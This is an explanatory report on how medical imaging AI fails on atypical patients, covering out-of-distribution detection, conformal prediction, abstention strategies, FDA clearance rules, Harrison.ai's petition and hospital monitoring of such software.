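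Of the 43 recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE or in the safety notices of 18 European countries. The researchers matched records by product and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some matches. But if about half of the products with an acknowledged fault had no report, a lack of reports is poor evidence that a product has no fault.

The strength of the inference depends on the chance that a harmful error produces a recognisable report. If that chance is r for each of N independent harms, the probability of finding no reports is (1 − r)^N. The table shows how many harms there would have to be for that probability to fall below 5%.

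| Chance that a harm produces a recognisable report | Number of harms |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For an atypical patient, r is the chance that someone files a report multiplied by the chance that the report mentions the unusual anatomy or disease. If people reported 5% of these harms and one-fifth of the reports mentioned the unusual feature, r would be 1%. Nearly 300 patients could then have been harmed without any recognisable report. The 5% and the one-fifth are assumptions, since nobody has measured either.

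The absence of reports is better evidence about some harms than others. If software had caused many sudden deaths that doctors immediately traced to it, r would be high and MAUDE would probably contain at least a few reports. But r is probably low for a cancer diagnosed a year late after both the software and the radiologist missed it, so the absence of reports is weak evidence of how often this happens.

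## How a system can recognise an unusual case and what it should then do

Adverse event reports are written after harm has occurred, but software that could recognise an unusual scan on arrival could warn the radiologist or withhold its answer before anyone acted on it. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection covers methods that flag an input as unlike the training data. Drift monitors compare thousands of recent scans with older ones, whereas OOD detection has to judge each scan separately.

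Some inputs are easy to flag. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy for a detector that separated 50 brain MRI scans from 50 photographs, X-rays and non-medical pictures. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that telling photographs of the retina from other images may also be fairly easy. Such a filter helps when someone uploads the wrong file. But a CT scan of a horseshoe kidney is a valid abdominal CT scan that differs from the training data in one organ. Success with photographs is weak evidence that a detector would flag it.

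### Confidence thresholds

The simplest method uses the probabilities that a classifier already produces. The software accepts a scan x if

max p(k | x) ≥ τ,

where k runs over the listed diagnoses and τ is a threshold, and flags the scan otherwise. With a threshold of 80%, it would accept a scan with a 90% probability of emphysema and flag one split between emphysema (50%) and fibrosis (45%).

A system can flag a case as unusual when its classifier gives no diagnosis a high probability. This works when the probability is split between familiar diagnoses, but it can fail on a disease that is not on the classifier's list, because the classifier may still give a high probability to one of the listed diagnoses. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, trained a classifier to distinguish the two most common types of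 lung cancer, then gave it slides of other diseases. A threshold that accepted 95% of the lung cancers also accepted 84% of the slides of glioblastoma, a brain tumour.

Confidence is more useful for a yes-or-no question about familiar images. Verboom and colleagues (2025) tried it on 41,469 Dutch screening mammograms, as AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* reports. The software estimated the probability p that the most suspicious area was cancer, and measured its uncertainty by the entropy,

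H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 when p is 50% and only 0.08 when p is 1%. According to Healthcare in Europe, the software decided alone whether to recall a woman if its uncertainty was low, and two radiologists read the remaining examinations. This strategy found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000 examinations, similar to standard double reading. Radiologists had to read only 61.9% of the examinations, as HealthManagement's *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports.

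A VLM does not automatically produce a probability for a written answer, and the models that Mayer and colleagues tested hardly ever chose "Unsure". In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) calculate a confidence score for Harrison.ai's report-drafting model from its internal activity, for instance from how widely it spreads its attention over the input. The score was about 0.8 on ordinary X-rays and 0.76 on Röntgen's early X-ray of a hand. When they gave the model a synthetic chest X-ray with an apple inside the chest, it identified the apple as a breast prosthesis with high confidence and repeated the answer when challenged. Mall and colleagues describe the score as an early version, not yet calibrated.

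### Disagreement among several models

A hospital usually cannot inspect the inside of a commercial product, but it can run other models on the same scan and compare the answers. If it runs five other models, the level of agreement is the share of the five that give the same answer as the product.

Fang and colleagues trained five models of different designs to detect brain haemorrhage and used them to check an FDA-cleared product on 2,919 CT scans.

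| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The product was wrong on 9% of the scans on which all five models agreed and on 35% of the rest, or 20% overall. Disagreement between the models is therefore a warning sign. But in 138 cases, nearly a quarter of the product's errors, all five made the same mistake. Most of those scans showed either a very faint haemorrhage or something that closely resembled one.

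Models trained on similar patients tend to learn similar priors, whatever their design. Five models trained without any scans of lymphangioleiomyomatosis could all wrongly agree that a patient with the disease has emphysema. The method also takes a lot of work to set up. Fang and colleagues trained their models on up to 18,370 labelled scans, with little benefit beyond about 10,000, and a hospital would have to repeat the work for each type of product.

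### Distance from the training data

A third method ignores the answer and measures how far a scan lies from the training examples. The developer calculates the average μ of the encoder's vectors for the training images, and the covariance Σ, which describes how those vectors usually vary. The Mahalanobis distance of a new image with vector z is

D(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)].

The detector measures how far an image is from the training images, giving more weight to differences in directions where the training images hardly vary. When there are several diagnoses, it uses the distance to the nearest one and flags the image if that distance is too large.

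Kahya and colleagues compared this with their own method, ZIO. For each familiar diagnosis, ZIO averages the vector of a single example slide with the vector of a written description such as "lung adenocarcinoma". It then flags a new slide if it is not similar enough to any of these averages. The table gives each method's AUC for separating unfamiliar slides from familiar ones.

| Unfamiliar slides | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance | ZIO |
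|---|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Harmless lung disease that resembles cancer | Not given | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Rare lung cancers | Not given | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Both distance methods did better than confidence on tumours of other organs, but the rare lung cancers, the closest match to an atypical case, were the hardest for ZIO. Even the figures for lung disease may be too favourable, because the unfamiliar slides in the last two rows came from different collections from the familiar ones. The detectors may therefore have picked up differences between laboratories as well as between diseases. This cannot explain the results in the first two rows, where all the slides came from the same collection.

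Because ZIO needs only one slide per diagnosis, it can also flag unfamiliar cases for a model that diagnoses rare diseases. It distinguished seven rare brain tumour types, treated as familiar, from 118 other types with an AUC of 0.93. But at the threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar tumours, it also accepted 28% of the others.

### Anomaly detection trained on normal tissue

Anomaly detection starts from healthy images, which are plentiful, and treats any departure from them as suspicious. In one common version, developers train a network to compress normal images and rebuild them. The network then tries to rebuild a new image x, and the difference between x and the result x̂ gives an anomaly score,

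A(x) = ‖x − x̂‖².

A network trained only to reconstruct images of healthy tissue should reconstruct a tumour badly, so the anomaly score rises and a map of the differences between the original image and the reconstruction shows where the tumour is. This approach does not require a list of possible diseases in advance. *Quantitative Benchmarking of Anomaly Detection Methods in Digital Pathology* (2025), which compares 23 methods, notes that tissue is difficult to analyse because its patterns repeat and the border between normal and abnormal is often blurred.

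Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*, extended the idea from normal tissue to all common findings. In their stomach and colon biopsies, the ten most common findings made up about 90% of cases, and 56 other diseases made up the rest. From these biopsies, they trained only on the common findings, and they added unrelated images as examples of what does not belong, a method called outlier exposure. The best model detected the 56 rarer diseases with an AUC of 0.95 in the stomach and 0.91 in the colon.

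*AI Versus GI Disease* (Allerton, 2024) reports these AUCs as 95% and 91% "accuracy", which is a different measure. The corresponding figures for cancers were higher, at 97.7% and 96.9%. Klauschen, a pathologist involved in the research, estimates in LMU's *AI in medicine* that the system could diagnose a quarter to a third of cases automatically. A pathologist would still need to diagnose the other two thirds or more, although only about 10% of cases are rare.

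*Deep learning based automatic detection algorithm for acute intracranial haemorrhage*, a 2023 clinical trial, tested software that combined a haemorrhage detector with anomaly detection trained on normal brain scans. The researchers think the combination may have improved the software's accuracy.

Anatomical variants could be a weak point for this approach. A horseshoe kidney is made of ordinary kidney tissue, so a detector that examines small patches might find nothing unusual in any of them. A detector that examines the whole abdomen is more likely to flag the kidney, but it would also flag scars, implants and harmless oddities.

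### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of diagnoses instead of one, and makes the set large enough that it omits the correct diagnosis no more often than a stated error rate. It works with any classifier. For example, a classifier might give probabilities for emphysema, fibrosis and "no disease", and a hospital might tolerate an error rate α of 20%.

1. The hospital collects scans with known diagnoses that the developer did not use for training. Nine are enough for this example.
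2. For each scan, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct diagnosis. Suppose the scores, in order, are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90.
3. It takes the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.60.
4. For a new scan, the set contains every diagnosis with a score of 0.60 or less, which means a probability of at least 40%.

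| Emphysema | Fibrosis | No disease | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 10% | 5% | Emphysema |
| 48% | 45% | 7% | Emphysema or fibrosis |
| 36% | 34% | 30% | Empty set |

A set with one diagnosis can serve as an answer, and the other two scans would go to a radiologist. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) writes the guarantee as

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

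where Y is the correct diagnosis and C(X) is the set for scan X.

The proof assumes that the ten scans, nine old and one new, are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, as if the hospital had drawn them at random from the same patients. The new scan's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth. The set leaves out the correct diagnosis only if the new score exceeds the eighth-lowest old score, which would rank it ninth or tenth, and the chance of that is 2 in 10.

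The 20% is an average over all the patients a hospital might draw. Suppose a hospital chooses an error rate of 10% and has 10,000 patients, 100 of them atypical. The guarantee allows about 1,000 errors. If 940 fall on typical patients and 60 on atypical ones, the guarantee still holds, even though the error rate is 9.5% for typical patients and 60% for atypical ones. A patient with lymphangioleiomyomatosis is not a random draw from people with emphysema, fibrosis and healthy lungs, and her score would probably rank last almost every time. If her scan looked like the first row of the table, the output would be "emphysema" alone. No set could contain the right diagnosis, because her disease is not on the list.

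Olsson and colleagues applied the method to their prostate cancer model at a stated error rate of 0.1%. The set could contain "benign", "cancer" or both, and they flagged a biopsy for a pathologist if the set contained both.

| | Ordinary biopsies (794) | Unusual tissue (179) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without conformal prediction | 14 | 44 |
| Errors with conformal prediction | 1 | 3 |
| Biopsies flagged for a pathologist | 175 (22%) | 143 (80%) |

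On unusual tissue, conformal prediction removed 41 of the 44 errors, mostly by declining to answer. The system correctly cleared none of the 108 unusual but benign biopsies. It flagged 106 and labelled the other two, both containing Cowper's glands, as cancer. The error rate was 1.7% across all the unusual tissue, about 17 times the stated rate, and 2 out of 6 for Cowper's glands. The method never produced an empty set for this tissue, although an empty set is supposed to indicate an image very different from the training data.

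The guarantee also fails when the scanner or laboratory changes, because the new slides are not exchangeable with the old ones. In the same study, the error rate on slides from a different scanner exceeded the tolerated rate at every level tested.

One remedy is to calibrate each group separately, which guarantees the error rate within that group. Olsson and colleagues did this for benign tissue and cancer. But someone has to identify the group beforehand, which is impossible if nobody has noticed the variant. The group also needs at least 999 calibration cases before the formula above can exclude any diagnosis at an error rate of 0.1%, and collecting that many is impractical for a condition as rare as situs inversus. Olsson and colleagues had 471 benign and 366 cancerous biopsies for calibration, so their 0.1% is better understood as a very strict threshold than as a proven error rate.

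Small groups also cause problems in practice. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) used conformal prediction to forecast the course of Alzheimer's disease, producing a range of values instead of a set of diagnoses. With standard calibration, the ranges missed the true value too often in 44% of high-risk subgroups. Calibrating each subgroup separately raised that share to 71%, because there were too few patients to estimate well how wide the range had to be. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) notes that methods designed to protect subgroups often produce much larger sets, which are less useful to a doctor.

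### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose that 1% of scans are atypical, and that a detector flags 90% of those and correctly passes 95% of the others.

| | Atypical | Typical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, are correct. A radiologist who reads 100 scans a day would get about six flags, and usually no more than one would be real. For situs inversus alone, with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, there would be roughly 500 false flags for each correct one.

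If 1% of scans are atypical, raising a detector's sensitivity would do little to make its flags more reliable. Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, as Kahya and colleagues did. At that setting, only 17% of flagged scans would be atypical, even if the detector caught every atypical scan. For half of the flagged scans to be atypical at 90% sensitivity, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.1%.

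Not every correct flag prevents an error, either. The prostate model was wrong on about a quarter of unusual biopsies. At that rate, only about 22 of the 90 correctly flagged scans would have had a wrong answer. Conformal flags are even less specific to atypical cases, since they also pick out difficult ordinary cases. If 1% of biopsies were unusual, about 3.5% of the flagged biopsies would contain unusual tissue at the flag rates Olsson and colleagues found.

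A 15% chance may still justify a second look, since it is well above the 1% threshold that applies when a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. This assumes the radiologist takes later flags as seriously as the first, which becomes less likely if five in six are false alarms.

### Five possible responses

Once software has flagged a scan, it can respond in several ways. For a horseshoe kidney, the output might be:

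| Response | Possible output |
|---|---|
| Give the best guess | Two normal kidneys |
| Decline to answer | Kidneys not assessed |
| Describe without a diagnosis | A band of tissue joins the lower ends of the kidneys across the midline |
| State the conflict | Kidneys are usually separate, but these appear to be joined |
| Ask for more information | Please supply any earlier abdominal scans |

Abstention means declining to answer and passing the case to a person. The best response to an unusual case depends largely on who sees the output and what that person does next.

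Triage software can't abstain completely, because every scan needs a place in the queue. A best guess is reasonable because a radiologist will read the scan anyway, but an unusual haemorrhage with a low score could wait for hours. Moving every flagged scan to the front would prevent that, but in the example above, 495 typical scans would also move ahead and delay patients with real emergencies. A compromise is to leave the scan in its place and mark it "not assessed", so that nobody mistakes the missing alert for a negative result.

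A description or a statement of conflict adds little to triage, because nobody reads it until they open the scan. The patient's history is more useful if the software can retrieve it automatically, since waiting for a doctor to reply would defeat the purpose of triage. For example, a record of brain surgery the day before could have explained the packing material that Aidoc's product marked as a bleed.

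In Fang and colleagues' study, a check by other models appeared better at withdrawing false alerts than at finding missed bleeds. They estimated the effect in a setting where 5% of patients have a haemorrhage, assuming that radiologists corrected every error they were warned about. Accuracy rose by 38% in relative terms among scans the product had flagged, with a false warning rate of 0.14%, but by only 0.41% among scans it had passed, with a false warning rate of 1.4%.

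Software that marks findings for a radiologist often leaves an atypical scan unmarked, and the radiologist may then search it less thoroughly. Notifying the radiologist when the software cannot assess a scan could undo some of that harm. In Taib and colleagues' study, the typical reader found 39% of the cancers the software had missed, compared with 71% when reading without it. If the software declined to assess 80% of those cases, and radiologists then read them as carefully as they would without software, they would find about 65% of the cancers overall. Both conditions are assumptions, and the second is doubtful in a department where most such notices are false alarms.

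Stating the conflict would tell the radiologist where to look and why. The heat maps from Dippel and colleagues' system already show where by colouring the tissue that does not fit. But inexperienced readers tend to accept a machine's false alarms, so a confidently worded note about joined kidneys could lead to an unnecessary scan. Readers might give less weight to a question, such as "Are the kidneys joined?", than to a statement.

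A best guess is most harmful in a drafted report, because it appears as a fluent sentence that the radiologist has to notice and delete. Harrison.ai's system rejects inputs it identifies as out-of-distribution (OOD), but Mall and colleagues acknowledge that no confidence signal can fully prevent errors like the apple. Rejecting the whole scan is also wasteful when only one organ is unusual. If the problem is in the kidneys, for example, the software could draft the rest of the report and leave the kidney section blank, which would force the radiologist to look at them.

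Some evidence supports having a system describe or point to a finding without naming a disease. On one set of chest X-rays, the area that most influenced Harrison.ai's model fell within the region radiologists had marked in 90% of cases, but the model's answer was correct in only 61%. It often used the right part of the image but drew the wrong conclusion. On fracture X-rays, the model did better on the answer (90%) than on the area (79%). The two percentages measure different things, so the comparison is only rough.

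Even without a diagnosis, a description can still reflect the learned prior, as when a model reports "two kidneys of normal size" in a patient who does not have them. Stating that the image conflicts with expectation requires more, because the software needs a separate estimate from each, and a VLM normally produces a single answer that mixes them. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained probes on models' internal activations, which might supply a second estimate to compare with the written reply. But the researchers also found that a model's accuracy could change by up to 10 percentage points depending on the correct option's position in the list, so a disagreement between probe and reply might have nothing to do with the patient's anatomy.

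Asking for history and earlier scans makes most sense for surgical changes, such as a removed lung. Developers could have the model record its findings from the image before it receives the history, to keep a mistaken note from overriding the image. This would also reveal any conflict between the findings and the history.

If no radiologist will read the scan, no one will check the system's best guess about an atypical patient, so it is essential that the system abstain and hand the case to a person. Any description it gives of the scan or of conflicting evidence is then useful mainly as notes for that person.

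The Dutch mammography strategy shows that abstention can preserve average results while software alone decides 38% of examinations. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations that considered relying on software more heavily, with radiologists reading only the examinations it rated as high risk. Human reading would fall by about 70%, and the programme would miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Giving the software earlier scans did not significantly change its AUC. That result weakens the case for requesting them routinely, but an average over all women cannot show whether they helped the minority with scars or clips.

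Neither result shows how often the software was confidently wrong about an unusual cancer, but the prostate study gives some idea. When the conformal system gave a single answer, it was wrong on 1 of 619 ordinary biopsies and 3 of 36 biopsies with unusual tissue. The comparison includes only four errors, but the second rate is about 50 times the first, even at a setting so cautious that the system sent 80% of the unusual biopsies to a pathologist.

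Verboom expects that some women will eventually go home without a radiologist looking at their mammograms, but said in RSNA's *AI Improves Mammogram Interpretation* that "we're not there yet". Verboom said the next step should ideally be a prospective trial. Radiologists in such a trial would also have to reread a sample of the examinations the software was most certain about, to find its errors on rare cancers.

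## Regulation and monitoring in hospitals

Whether anyone looks for errors on unusual cases depends largely on what regulators require before a product is sold and what hospitals check once they have it.

### Evidence for 510(k) clearance

The FDA puts most software that reads scans in Class II, for devices of moderate risk. The agency's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025) explains that a manufacturer may not sell such a device until the FDA has found it substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Broadly, the new device must have the same intended use as the older one and be as safe and effective. If nobody measured how well the older device found unusual cancers, the comparison sets no standard for finding them.

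Each type of device must also meet its own requirements, known as special controls. For detection and diagnosis software, the test set must include enough cases from each important patient group to estimate performance in that group. Examples in the regulations include groups defined by patients' other diseases or by how staff took the image. Patients with surgical scars or a horseshoe kidney could qualify, but the regulations don't mention them, so the manufacturer or the FDA's reviewers have to think of them.

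Even a few labelled cases can help. If the software finds 6 of 15 cancers of an unusual form, its estimated sensitivity for that form is 40%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% to 64%, but it would alert a reviewer to a problem that the overall sensitivity does not show.

Many submissions also include a reader study, which the FDA calls a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study. It can show whether readers do worse on cancers the software misses, but it is expensive. If 15 radiologists read 300 scans twice, they make 9,000 readings. Adding 100 rare cases would require another 3,000, which gives manufacturers a financial reason to leave them out.

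### Labels and planned updates

The special controls also require the label to describe situations in which the software may fail or perform below expectations, for example in certain groups of patients. A manufacturer can warn only about weaknesses it has looked for, but it knows which patients it left out of its studies. A radiologist who knew that the CINA-CSpine study excluded people with metal implants would be less reassured when the software left a scan of a surgically repaired neck unmarked.

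A warning about an AI product's limitations helps only if the radiologist sees it. In a letter to the FDA, the American College of Radiology (2025), a professional body for radiologists, recommended showing users a product's limitations and the population it was trained on at the point of use. A warning could also appear automatically when the patient's record mentions an implant.

Manufacturers often want to change a product after clearance, for instance by retraining it. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) describes the intended changes and the tests each must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress formally authorised them.

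A manufacturer could use a plan to add mammograms from women with previous breast surgery every year. Whether that protects them depends on the tests. Suppose a test set contains 950 ordinary cancers and 50 unusual ones:

| | Ordinary cancers found | Unusual cancers found | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 902 | 20 | 92.2% |
| After the update | 912 | 12 | 92.4% |

The update would pass a rule that overall sensitivity must not fall, even though it misses two in five of the unusual cancers that the software used to find. Applying the same rule separately to unusual cancers would block the update.

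### Harrison.ai's petition

On 22 October 2025, Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to let experienced manufacturers sell some radiology software for detection, diagnosis and triage without 510(k) review. Under the proposal, a company with one clearance for detection or diagnosis software could have launched other products of those kinds without review. For example, a company with a cleared lung nodule detector could have started selling a fracture detector. To launch triage software without review, a company would have needed an earlier clearance for triage software.

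In return, manufacturers would have had to monitor their products after sale and include the instructions in the user interface. They would also have had to limit supply to sites that trained their staff and whose users were qualified to interpret images without the software. All existing special controls would have stayed in force.

AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* traces the idea to a proposal from the first Trump administration. That plan used adverse event reports in MAUDE to help decide which devices could skip review, according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*. The reports were a poor basis for an exemption because hospitals and manufacturers report so few errors by software that reads scans.

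Harrison.ai mainly argued that AI could improve access to radiology. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 American radiologists by 2033 and estimates that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. In rural areas, a chest X-ray taken at night may go unread for a long time. The company argues that software that checks for more than 100 findings could help doctors catch disease sooner, but its nine FDA clearances cover only 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain CT scans.

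This argument has some force for patients with rare diseases, which software with a short list of findings does not flag. Harrison.ai also points out that manufacturers sometimes remove findings from a product in response to the FDA's comments, and that the agency does not track how often this happens. The rarest findings are probably the most likely to be removed, because evidence for them is the hardest to collect. But an untested product is also most likely to be wrong about those findings, so a longer list would help only if somebody checked that the software worked on them.

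### What radiologists told the FDA

The FDA published the petition on 29 December 2025 and took comments until 27 February 2026. Harrison.ai counted 48 comments. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that most of them opposed the exemption.

The American College of Radiology (2026) neither endorsed nor rejected the petition. Its members doubted that one clearance proves a company can develop a different product for another part of the body. They also objected that hospitals and radiology practices would have to take over the work of checking software, for which they receive no dedicated payment. Large hospitals might manage this, but small practices would mostly have to trust the manufacturer.

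If the FDA did grant the exemption, the college wanted a public summary of each product's performance, because exempt products would no longer have the summaries that accompany 510(k) clearances. It also wanted manufacturers to supply exempt products only to sites that joined an independent national registry, which would break down results by patient group.

The Radiological Society of North America opposed the petition outright. RSNA (2026) warned that failures of radiology AI may go unnoticed because they appear as missed findings or delayed diagnoses rather than as an obvious malfunction. It argued that each new use brings its own failures, and that monitoring after sale was not developed enough to replace review before sale. It proposed making change control plans compulsory and letting radiologists as well as vendors report changes in performance directly to the FDA. Vendors would also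 have to document every modification and keep old versions available, which would help hospitals check whether an update had caused an error.

### The FDA's refusal

The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. By law, the petition would have succeeded automatically if the agency had not answered within 180 days, a period that ended around 20 April. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the FDA considered the exemption contrary to the public interest and beyond the agency's legal powers.

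Much of the dispute concerned one of the factors the FDA considers when exempting a Class II device. Under this factor, users should be able to detect any change that affects safety before it causes harm, or the change should not materially increase the risk of a wrong diagnosis. The petition stated that such changes are "readily detected by users, licensed radiologists", who can look at the images themselves, or by routine testing.

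In its letter, which Carey quotes, the FDA replied that doctors may not know a patient's true condition until the software's output has led to a misdiagnosis. It gave the example of screening mammography, where a doctor often cannot tell a correct mark from a false alarm without a biopsy.

The FDA's answer is stronger for disease than for anatomy. A radiologist who examines the kidneys on a good CT scan can see that they are joined, whatever the software reports. But experiments on automation bias suggest that radiologists may not always look carefully enough.

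The legal test also concerns changes to a device, which are harder to notice than single errors. Suppose an update raises the miss rate for a rare form of cancer from 10% to 60%. A hospital that sees five such patients a year would go from one miss every two years to three misses a year. If a dozen radiologists share the work, none of them is likely to notice the increase.

The FDA also argued that a clearance does not show that a manufacturer can develop other products well. For one type of CAD software, it had put every 510(k) cleared over several years on hold at some point, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of the manufacturers already had a clearance for similar software. Harrison.ai concludes instead that a standard nobody meets at the first attempt should be reconsidered. The holds are consistent with both views. Data on how often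 they led manufacturers to change their products, rather than only submit more paperwork, would be more informative.

The FDA suggested that manufacturers use change control plans to achieve some of the petition's aims. Harrison.ai replied that these plans do not change the underlying evidence requirements. It now supports proposals from the public comments to accept tests of the software alone instead of MRMC studies and to use more data from other countries.

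Testing the software alone would make rare cases much cheaper to include, because 100 extra scans would need reference diagnoses but no extra readings by radiologists. However, these tests would not show how radiologists respond when the software is wrong. Foreign data could supply more rare cases, because products sold in many countries have already processed scans from many more unusual patients than an American study could recruit.

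### Questions about generative AI

Harrison.ai's petition concerned conventional software. The FDA is still deciding what evidence to ask for on products such as report drafters. In its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency invited answers to 26 questions but set no policy.

The FDA suggests judging a product's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The independence of AI that drafts radiology reports is difficult to judge. It only gives information to a radiologist, yet Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists assigning a diagnosis among the functions the agency would treat as taking action.

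The FDA proposes an approach to pre-sale testing modelled on how doctors qualify. The manufacturer would first test the finished product on benchmarks, much like an examination, and then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, for example by running the product on current patients while hiding its output from the staff who treat them. Not every product would need a prospective study.

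Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies win clearance, lists the ten proposed benchmark topics. Several could expose errors on atypical scans:

| Topic | What the FDA would look for | Possible use with atypical scans |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration, uncertainty and deferral | False confidence | Does the model admit doubt about a horseshoe kidney? |
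| Information gathering and analysis | Settling on a diagnosis too early | Does it consider a rare disease that resembles a common one? |
| Robustness | Different answers to repeated or reworded questions | Does the number of kidneys change with the wording? |
| Subgroup performance | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent or literacy | None, unless the FDA adds groups defined by anatomy or surgery |

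The comparison with doctors has a weakness. Examiners test a radiologist on a sample of cases because someone who passes can usually handle others. The models that Mayer and colleagues tested did not generalise in this way, so a benchmark of ordinary cases would have overstated their competence.

The FDA also considers comparing a product with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with the median practicing clinician. A panel is useful for open-ended reports, which have no single correct wording. For rare diseases, the median clinician is a lower standard, because a product could meet it while missing the same diseases that most clinicians miss.

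After a product is sold, its manufacturer might repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and monitor for drift. A random sample would contain few unusual patients. If clinicians reviewed 500 drafted reports on abdominal scans every three months, they would expect to see one person with a horseshoe kidney each time. A review of 500 chest X-ray reports would have only a 5% chance of including anyone with situs inversus. Reviewers could find more of these patients by selecting reports that radiologists had heavily edited, or patients whose records mention surgery or a known variant.

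Repeated benchmarks matter more for generative products because another company may supply and update the underlying model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that a change control plan must specify changes in advance, which is hard to do for these updates. The FDA asks whether model developers could voluntarily give it confidential files on their models, including known failures and subgroup results. If a file covered anatomical variants, every company that builds on the same model could learn about its problems with them.

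The most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in exchange for better monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which has argued for this since 2024, points out that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. The argument is stronger for rare variants, because a study of several hundred patients includes almost nobody with a given variant, while a widely used product will process scans from hundreds of people who have it.

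However, monitoring can use those cases only if someone identifies them and establishes the right answer. This seldom happens now, so for atypical patients the exchange would replace a weak test with an even weaker one. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) adds that the FDA has offered similar exchanges for other devices but has been reluctant to make them, and that some of the monitoring proposals may need new legal powers.

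The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. By early November the FDA had more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-scale approach but asks the FDA to refine it, and warns that a badly judged framework could delay patients' access. Covington thinks formal policy may take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and important guidance followed only years later.

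### Testing and monitoring in hospitals

A hospital can test a product without waiting for new rules. In its 2025 letter, the American College of Radiology describes a process that some institutions complete in three to six months. They run the software on past scans with known diagnoses, try it on current patients in a limited part of the hospital, and then release it to all users while continuing to monitor it. The software needs another check when there is a new version, scanner or imaging protocol, or when the hospital's patient population changes.

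A trial on 2,000 abdominal scans would include about four people with a horseshoe kidney. A trial on 2,000 chest X-rays would have about an 18% chance of including anyone with situs inversus. The test on past scans is a better way to check performance on atypical scans, because the hospital can choose the cases. A hospital with abdominal scans from 50,000 people might find up to 100 examples by searching old reports for "horseshoe kidney". It could also search for removed lungs, implants and other features common among its patients. The search finds only cases that a radiologist recognised and mentioned, but it takes little time and needs no new images.

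The usual way to monitor the software after release is to compare its output with the radiologist's final report and log every disagreement. An expert can then review these cases, since either the software or the radiologist may be wrong. Such a log could help identify errors on atypical scans. For example, if a drafted report describes two normal kidneys and the radiologist changes this to a horseshoe kidney, the edit records both the error and the correct answer.

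But the radiologist usually writes the final report after seeing the software's output. When automation bias leads the radiologist to accept an error, the log records agreement. Suppose 100 women have an unusual form of breast cancer. The software marks 40 of the cancers, and radiologists report those 40 plus 23 of the other 60, in line with the 39% that Taib and colleagues measured for readers using software. The log counts the 37 cancers that both missed as agreements, so it shows only 63 cancers. Because the software found 40 of those 63, its sensitivity appears to be 63% when it is really 40%.

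The hospital can correct for this by adding biopsy results and later diagnoses, or by having a radiologist reread a random sample without seeing the software's output. Such rereading revealed the missed lung clots in the Swedish study.

The college's registry, Assess-AI, combines such comparisons from many hospitals. Software at each site collects the AI output, the final report, and details such as the scanner and software version. It removes information that identifies the patient before sending the data to the registry. A hospital can then compare its results with national figures. If agreement falls at every site after the same update, the update is the likely cause. If it falls at only one site, staff there can look for a local cause, such as a new imaging protocol.

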